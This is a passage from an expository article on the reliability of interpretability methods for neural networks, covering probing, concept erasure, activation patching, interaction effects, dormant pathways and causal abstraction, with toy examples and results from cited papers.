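A probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately without this information. Removing information about parts of speech hurt predictions far more than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them erased 738 of the 768 dimensions at this point in BERT, and erasing almost any 738 would ruin its predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much removal hurt predictions, although six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

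BERT's input included the words in this experiment. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. An earlier layer may also have used the phrase boundaries before the researchers removed them.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a similar gap in latent reasoning models. Instead of writing out intermediate steps in words, these models carry them out in "latent thoughts", activations that they feed back into themselves. Earlier researchers had decoded what seemed to be a systematic search from the latent thoughts of one such model, Coconut, as it looked for a path through a graph. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model in the same way, but replaced the fed-back activations with fixed, learned inputs. The control showed the same pattern, so the pattern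 wasn't evidence that the feedback carried out a search.

They then removed the latent thoughts. Coconut's accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. The graph result alone could mean that the model used its latent thoughts when it had them and switched to another method when it didn't. To check, the researchers gave the model a different question and copied in the latent thoughts from the original one. On the graph task, this did nothing to restore the original answer, which suggests that the latent thoughts had little influence even when they were present. These were small models based on GPT-2, and a variant with a different training schedule did better at arithmetic when its latent thoughts were removed, so the results may not apply to latent reasoning in general.

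### Why erasing one concept damages others

Amnesic probing relies on the probe to find the right directions. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use features correlated with a concept even when the concept's own features alone would give perfect accuracy.

Here is an invented example. A classifier judges whether reviews are positive, using activations with one coordinate for length and one for sentiment. It reads only the sentiment coordinate and is always right. Most long reviews in the data are positive:

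| Reviews | Share | Length | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and positive, or short and negative | 90% | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| Very long and negative, or very short and positive | 10% | 3 or −3 | −1 or 1 |

We train a linear probe to tell long reviews from short ones, requiring a score of at least 1 for long reviews and at most −1 for short ones. A weight of 1 on length and 0 on sentiment meets this requirement, and so does a weight of 0.5 on each. With the equal weights, an ordinary long review scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a very long negative one scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Training tends to favour small weights, and the equal weights have a smaller sum of squares (0.5 instead of 1), so the probe ends up using sentiment as much as length.

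Erasing the probe's direction replaces the sentiment coordinate with half the difference between sentiment and length. For the ordinary 90% of reviews, that value is zero, so the classifier can only guess. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on length.

Elazar and colleagues check for this kind of damage by giving the removed property back to the network, retraining its final part and seeing whether performance recovers. In this example it would recover completely, because adding the length label (1 or −1) to what is left of the sentiment coordinate gives the right sign for every review. So the check can pass even when removing one concept has destroyed another, as long as the two are closely correlated. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated properties may be lost even when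 performance recovers.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real classifiers. They trained each classifier on examples in which the concept never varied, so using the concept could not help it classify them, and then applied the same erasure procedure. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero.

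Stopping erasure early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, sentence length matched the main label 80% of the time. Erasure made the classifier depend on length, which it had previously ignored. By the time accuracy started to drop, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Better probes wouldn't remove the difficulty entirely. In the example, length and sentiment agree for 90% of reviews, so even if length were erased perfectly, a new probe could still predict it with 90% accuracy from sentiment alone. Erasing until probes predict length no better than chance would therefore mean erasing sentiment as well.

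### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers can also change a property's value instead of removing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The correct choice depends on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, not on the number of the nearby noun, "keys".

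They scored each edit in two ways, using probes that took no part in the editing. Completeness measures how fully the edit changes its target. If an edit is meant to turn "singular" into "plural" and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit is meant to remove the number information, the probe should give each option 50%. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes another property, here the number of the nearby noun. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but not at all complete, so they combined the scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

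| Method, applied to BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear change of value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear change of value (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Removal with repeated probes (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Removal with a small set of directions (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP is the erasure procedure Elazar and colleagues used. A completeness of 0.33 means the probe was still about 83% confident in one of the two options on average. Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective, and no method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear edits worked better than the linear one in layers 1 to 9 and worse after that.

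Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it has no clear target. An edit from singular to plural corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", but no English sentence has a subject with no grammatical number. The probes had not been trained on activations with number removed, so some of the low completeness may come from the probes rather than the removal.

The probes that produced these scores could also have learned a confounded feature, so the researchers trained them on sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. They could do this because they had chosen the second property themselves. A selectivity of 0.72 therefore does not measure changes the edit may have made to the tense, the topic or anything else. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to a larger model, Llama-3-8B, and a small one, Pythia-70M. Its new method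 had a higher combined score than AlterRep and two nonlinear methods in most tests, but these measures still cover only properties for which someone has trained a probe.

### Changing the text instead of the activations

Another approach is to change the concept in the text and leave the network unchanged. For *CEBaB* (2022), people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one concept at a time, for example by turning praise for the food into criticism. The difference between a model's outputs for the two versions estimates the concept's effect on the output for that review. Researchers can check whether an explanation method, such as erasing the concept from the activations, gives a similar estimate.

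*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that many popular methods did poorly on this test and were often no better than a simple baseline that compares reviews with matching concepts. The paper also says the benchmark is limited because its reviews are short and involve only four concepts, and because a person's rewrite only approximates the review that a different meal would have produced.

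LIBERTy therefore generates its texts from an explicit structural causal model. In its dataset of job applications, the causal model specifies how an applicant's characteristics affect one another, and a language model turns the result into a CV. The researchers change one characteristic by hand, recalculate everything it affects, and have the language model write a new CV with the same background noise, including the template and the writer's persona. The other two datasets are about diagnosing diseases and predicting workplace violence.

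Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models. The best method overall compared texts with similar representations in a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, but it left much room for improvement. They also found that GPT-4o's predictions changed very little with demographic characteristics, possibly because of how OpenAI trained it after pretraining.

The language model always writes the same text from the same inputs, so the effect of each change is exact for this artificial process. But that effect includes the effects of anything else the language model changes along with the chosen concept. For example, if the model wrote shorter CVs for one group of applicants, the effect of length would count as part of the effect of belonging to that group. These comparisons also show only how a concept in the text affects the output, not which activations carry the effect.

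## What does changing an activation actually measure?

To find out which activations carry an effect, researchers usually use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

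1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and see whether the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If pasting a different activation into a component changes the model's output about where a landmark is, the component seems to matter for recalling that location. Researchers can test every component this way without knowing what its numbers mean, then rank the components by how much the output changes. The ranking is easy to misread, though, because the change also depends on the other components and on which activation the researcher pastes in.

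### The natural indirect effect

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. In the smoking example, the mediator was tar. In activation patching, the cause is the choice of prompt and the mediator is the component.

Let a be the prompt whose output we want to explain and a′ the prompt we compare it with. M(a) is the component's activation on prompt a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the network runs on a but the component has its value from a′. The usual estimand is the natural indirect effect, averaged over many pairs of prompts:

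Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

This is the loss from "switching off" one component, meaning giving it the value it has on the other prompt. One can also start from a′ and restore one component to its value on a, as in the landmark example:

Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call this second quantity the pure indirect effect in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). They note that Pearl originally called it the "natural indirect effect", so "natural indirect effect" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

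*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that researchers can compute the effect of changing an activation exactly for any given pair of prompts, but the effect is hard to interpret.

### Two toy circuits

Suppose two circuits each have two components, A and B. In both circuits, A and B are on (1) for prompt a and off (0) for prompt a′. The first circuit outputs 1 only if both components are on. The second outputs 1 if at least one is on.

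| | Output needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from switching off A | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from switching off B | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from switching off both | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring only A | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring only B | 0 | 1 |

When an output needs two components, switching off either one removes the whole output, so the separate effects add up to twice the total. When either component is enough, switching off one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The results are reversed if the researcher starts with both switched off and restores one at a time. Restoring one then does nothing when the output needs both, and brings back the whole output when either is enough.

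All of these numbers are correct, but none is A's share of the output, because no such share exists when the effects of two components aren't additive.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this failure to add up with an interaction term:

interaction = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′, M(a′))

For component A, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the output needs both components and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either is enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the loss from switching a component off always equals the gain from restoring it plus the interaction. This is 1 = 0 + 1 in the first circuit and 0 = 1 − 1 in the second.

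The design of modern language models makes such interactions hard to avoid. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Patching one component changes its contribution but leaves the rest of the total unchanged, and later layers process the two together. The interaction would be zero if those layers only multiplied the total by fixed weights and added constants, but they also apply nonlinear functions.

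The interaction can be large only if changing the prompt greatly changes both the component and the rest of the network, and the later computation is strongly nonlinear between the two states. Similar prompts therefore produce little interaction. On a task where the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, switching components off and restoring them gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task where all the names in a sentence changed, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

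Some benchmarks for these methods use small programs compiled into networks, so that the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method can do well on these benchmarks even if it handles interaction badly.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between word positions. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass this information to three "name mover" heads, which copy the remaining name to the output.

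The researchers used 1,000 pairs of prompts to measure how strongly the model favoured the right name over the wrong one. The comparison prompt in each pair had the same template but new names, none of which appeared twice.

| Name mover head | Gain from restoring | Interaction | Loss from switching off | Rank by restoring | Rank by switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
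| Layer 9, head 6 | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| Layer 10, head 0 | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |

These heads resemble the circuit where either component is enough, since each contributes a lot alone but little when the others are working. The usual method ranks the second head almost last of the 144 because switching it off slightly improves the model's answers.

Ranking heads by restoring them instead of switching them off would rank the name movers correctly but miss other heads. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name are all in the top 26 when ranked by switching off, but only one is when ranked by restoring. Restoring one of these heads on a prompt with no repeated name has little effect, because the rest of the circuit lacks the input it needs.

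The interactions would be smaller if the prompts were more similar. If the comparison prompt only swaps the two names, the two rankings nearly agree. But that prompt also contains a repeated name, so we can't use it to find the heads that detect repetition, and one head that ranked second with the new names falls out of the top 26.

Groups of heads can interact, so their separate effects may not add up. Switching off the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, and switching off the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Switching off all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than switching off the circuit alone. The other heads therefore raise the preference when the circuit is on and lower it when the circuit is off. Nobody could test every group for such interactions, because 144 heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups.

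Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. A large value indicates that a head's importance depends on the state of the rest of the network, but it doesn't show which other heads are responsible.

### Self-repair

When a researcher disables one component of a network, later components may change what they do and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work in which patching missed important components because normally inactive backups took over.

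GPT-2's indirect-object circuit has backups for its name mover heads, and Kevin Wang and colleagues found these backups only by disabling the name movers as a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that switching off one backup head lowered performance by 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 once all three name movers were off. Another head hurt performance in the intact model (−0.36) but helped it without the name movers (+0.24).

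Of the four "backup" heads that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, although all four had negative interactions. A negative interaction is therefore not enough to show that one particular head stands in for another.

Because of self-repair, switching off a component measures the loss that remains after the rest of the network has compensated. This measurement helps predict what would happen if an engineer deleted the component, but it can badly underestimate what the component contributes in normal operation.

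### The choice of replacement value

A patching score compares two activations, so it depends on the replacement as much as on the original. Suppose a component encodes only which city a landmark is in. Replacing its Eiffel Tower activation with the one for the Colosseum would change the model's answer, but using the one for the Louvre would not, because the Louvre is also in Paris. A researcher who tried only the Louvre would wrongly conclude that the component plays no part in recalling the city.

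Some researchers use the component's average activation over many prompts instead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that there may be no input that produces this average, so the split into a pure effect and an interaction no longer applies.

Méloux and colleagues treat a component's importance as a random quantity that depends on both prompts, rather than a fixed property of the component. They computed exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and found that the scores varied widely between prompts of the same kind. The same pattern appears in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, where the standard deviation of the restoring effect across prompts was larger than the average effect for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit.

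An average over 1,000 pairs of prompts can be precise and still describe few individual prompts well. Results also vary with the choice of method. When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once, including the type of replacement, they obtained many different circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small must name a year later than the one in the prompt.

### States the network never reaches by itself

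Even if every replacement value comes from a real prompt, together they may form a combination that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

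They prove that enough swaps of this kind will move activations outside the normal range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods on real models, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, and each produced activations that were distributed differently from the normal ones.

Later layers may respond to a patched activation in ways that they never do otherwise. The patch can then produce the expected output through a computation that the network doesn't normally use.

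### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues constructed a simple example. Researchers often patch only one direction within a component's activations, since a concept may occupy just one direction. The toy network has an input x, three hidden units and an output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only h₃ passes the input on to the output.

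Now we run the network on x = 1, which gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and patch from a run on x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). We patch only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the first two units. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds

4/√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction carried the input, but h₃ still has its old value of 1. The difference in h₁, which normally has no effect, has moved h₂ to a value it never otherwise takes.

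Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. A block of neurons in layer 8 lies between the heads that write the position of the repeated name and the heads that read it. Patching the whole block slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. But patching a direction in the block, found with distributed alignment search, reduced this preference by 46.7%. This method trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output.

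One part of this direction has no effect on the output of the weights that follow the block. When the researchers removed that part, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model then favoured the wrong name. Removing the corresponding part of this direction only lowered the reduction to 127.5%.

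Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways to be common. The block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Some directions among these will probably correlate with whatever information reaches the block. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

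They also found directions that made the larger GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark, and again the effect disappeared without the ignored part of the direction. Changing a fact at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact there. They recommend patching the residual stream, because every update to a word's position passes through it. They also recommend checking how the rest of the network writes and reads the direction.

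### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations nearly always vary partly in directions that the next step ignores, so a method isn't flawed just because it finds a direction with an ignored part.

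They applied the test to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test seems to wrongly reject h₃.

However, this calculation uses a direction shorter than length 1, while the patching formula requires length 1. Rescaling the direction removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The dormant direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because this network's output depends on only one direction and the test always ends up with that one. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from illusory ones.

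Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are more persuasive. The direction in GPT-2's layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, since their own searches have reached about 85% on another task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one that moves the model's preference almost halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

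Wu and colleagues also object that the landmark experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may encode only "give the other answer". This objection doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, because its test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

Both sides agree that patching the direction in the toy network produces 5. They disagree about how to divide the network into parts. If we rotate the coordinates of the first two units, the network computes x − x + x, and the patched direction carries one of the positive terms. In this description, the patch changes a variable that the network uses, though another variable normally cancels its effect.

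Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and call the distinction artificial in their toy network. In a real model, they consider heads and blocks of neurons meaningful parts because these seem to do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that many strong features cancel almost exactly. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on what researchers have observed about networks, since the patching result alone can't settle the question.

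### Harmless and harmful divergence

An unusual activation doesn't always invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. It can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output after the patch.

Their example is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Each of its three hidden units computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. If the three outputs add up to more than zero, the network answers A. The researchers patched the two B examples by adding the average difference between the A and B activations:

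| Example | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the answer to A in both cases, but in the first B example it does so only through unit 3, which no normal example activates. This can't be seen from the answers alone.

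A hidden pathway can also have side effects that appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and another input that can trigger it. Values of this input between 0.75 and 1 don't normally produce C, but they did after the patch. This side effect would not appear in an experiment that kept the input below 0.75.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The example supports the claim that adding this vector makes the network answer A, but not the claim that the network normally recognises A this way. Grant and colleagues offer no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. They were able to train patches to stay closer to normal activations without losing accuracy, but they warn that a smaller divergence may still activate a hidden pathway.

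### A benchmark with planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each planted unit has a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produces, so it stays inactive on all of these prompts and doesn't change the model's answers. A patch that pushes the activations beyond their normal range can activate the unit.

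In one task the model had to choose between "is" and "are", and in the other between "he" and "she". The patches were meant to make the model give the answer for a different subject, such as "she" after a sentence about a king. When a patch succeeded, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, the patch had worked through the wrong mechanism. They tested 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

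Some of the pathways were visible in individual neurons because they either used new units that are normally silent or sent extra input to one or 64 existing neurons, which could push those neurons out of their normal range. The "in-range" pathways spread their input over 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

A natural way to look for wrong mechanisms is to measure how far a patched activation lies from the nearest normal one. Liu and Chen compared this with a test of what happens later in the network, called hidden-pathway contribution:

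1. For each later neuron, record the range of values it takes when the model normally gives a particular answer.
2. Repeat the patched run, but keep every later neuron within its range for the answer that the patch produced.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

A second version first replaced each layer's activations with the closest match among combinations typical of that answer. The table shows how well each method ranks successes that used a planted pathway above genuine ones, with 0.5 being the score for guessing.

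| Pathways | Nearest-neighbour distance | Keeping neurons in range | Matching typical combinations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, all models | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| In-range, GPT-2 | 0.37–0.46 | 0.54–0.94 | 0.57–0.90 |
| In-range, both Pythia models | 0.25–0.54 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.73–0.85 |
| In-range, Qwen, "is" or "are" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| In-range, Qwen, "he" or "she" | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

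The nearest-neighbour distance was worse than guessing on the "he" or "she" task in every model, because patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer in the normal way often takes a larger one. A researcher who trusted only patches that stayed close to normal activations could therefore keep the wrong ones.

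The later test worked well on visible pathways, partly because it resembled the method Liu and Chen used to determine the right answer. They switched off the planted pathway, which is almost the same as holding a normally silent unit at zero. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and results on them depended on the model and the task.

Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. For GPT-2 on the "is" or "are" task, where the model's normal signal is strong, the share was only 0.2–7%.

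They then stopped the search from using the directions that normally carry most of the information. On the "he" or "she" task with visible pathways, the search still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that a search has found the model's normal mechanism.

In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. But when the search couldn't use the normal directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes on the "he" or "she" task with visible pathways still depended on planted ones.

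### How often does this happen in unmodified models?

Liu and Chen also applied the test to models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if out-of-range activity in later neurons contributed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard patching methods were suspicious. Even when the search couldn't use the main directions in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes were suspicious.

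Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result under this restriction. When only one main direction and the direction found by an ordinary search were excluded, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task were suspicious, as were 10 of 71 on the "he" or "she" task. All the suspicious successes came from patches at the last word of the prompt. Liu and Chen call these candidates because, without planted pathways, they can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong. Self-repair could also distort the test, since later layers may compensate when the test holds neurons within their normal range.

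The low numbers for GPT-2 and Pythia cover only hidden pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same test detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. It also examined only neurons at the last word, so it could have missed a pathway through attention heads or other words. Standard patches on these tasks therefore seem to rely very little on visible pathways, but in-range ones could be common and go undetected.

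## Is there only one correct causal explanation of a network?

Patching can show that a component matters, but researchers often want to know which algorithm the network follows. A network that adds numbers might carry the one as people do, or it might reach the same sums in another way. A network rarely has only one valid explanation by the standards researchers currently use. Some of these explanations differ only in wording, while others imply different results for experiments nobody has run.

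### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, treat both as causal models. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, with a translation τ from that part's activations to the variable's values. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every input x and intervention I,

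τ(L_I(x)) = H_τ(I)(τ(x))

We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate everything first and then intervene on the algorithm.

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. An interchange intervention is an activation patch carried out in both the network and the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the two outputs agree.

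Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It answers "true" if its output is above zero:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The proposed algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. Suppose we align p with h₁ and q with h₂. We run both the algorithm and the network on p = 0, q = 1, but take the value of the first variable from a run on p = 1, q = 1. The algorithm now has two true values and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which means "false". There are 16 possible pairs of inputs, and the results differ only on this one, so the accuracy for this variable is 15/16, or about 94%.

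The two neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation before each swap and restore it afterwards, one coordinate is exactly p and the other exactly q, and the accuracy is 100%. Distributed alignment search, the method from the previous section, finds such rotations by training them until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Grant and colleagues describe a more general version in which any reversible function can replace the rotation.

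In one of Geiger and colleagues' experiments, a network was given two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. The search found an alignment with 100% accuracy, while alignments that used whole neurons reached at most 73%.

They also found a perfect alignment in a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But the part of the network aligned with this variable split almost perfectly into separate encodings of the two words. BERT had apparently stored the words there rather than the relation between them, which was not evident from the perfect score.

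### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every valid explanation of networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms do this, for example:

- Check that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false.
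- Check whether "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true.

The researchers searched for circuits by deleting everything outside each possible circuit, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One reason for the large number is that a neuron can take more than two values. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an "or" gate if we count outputs above 0.5 as true, and an "and" gate if we count only outputs above 1.5 as true. Both readings are valid as long as they stay consistent with the neurons that follow.

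Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables. They tried only two algorithms by hand and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the score could not be used to tell which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. But this counting rule doesn't explain why two different algorithms both passed.

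Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. The decline was significant up to four gates, with no clear change after that. Language models perform far more than four tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but they are also far larger, which may increase it. A bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

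### Any network can match any algorithm

The XOR search allowed only simple mappings between neurons and logic gates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations before the swap, can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

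1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

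The result covers interchange interventions, where each new value comes from a run on another input.

In the proof, the alignment map itself runs the algorithm. Because the activations identify the input, the map can convert them into the value of the algorithm's variable, together with other numbers that still identify the input. In an ordinary run, reversing the map restores the original activations, so the network's output doesn't change.

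An interchange takes the variable's value from one input and the other numbers from another. If the new value differs from the old one, this combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can turn it into any activations, including ones that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. If the map does this for every such combination, the network gets a perfect score, whatever it does internally.

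The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect-object task from the previous section. Their algorithm had one internal variable, for whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The fifth condition is therefore not always needed in practice.

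Training doesn't always find a suitable map. On the task with two pairs of objects, one proposed algorithm copied the first object and did everything else in the last step. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, even with nonlinear maps.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in another way. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But if researchers allow any map, a perfect score is no evidence that their explanation is correct. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complex a map may be. A powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network, so researchers had the same argument about probes, and they never settled it.

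Testing a map on new kinds of input can reveal some failures to generalize. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed this failure because they reused the training names.

### Which of the twelve neurons matter?

Pretrained language models are too large to search completely, but researchers have also found multiple explanations in them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that each perform the indirect-object task perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%.

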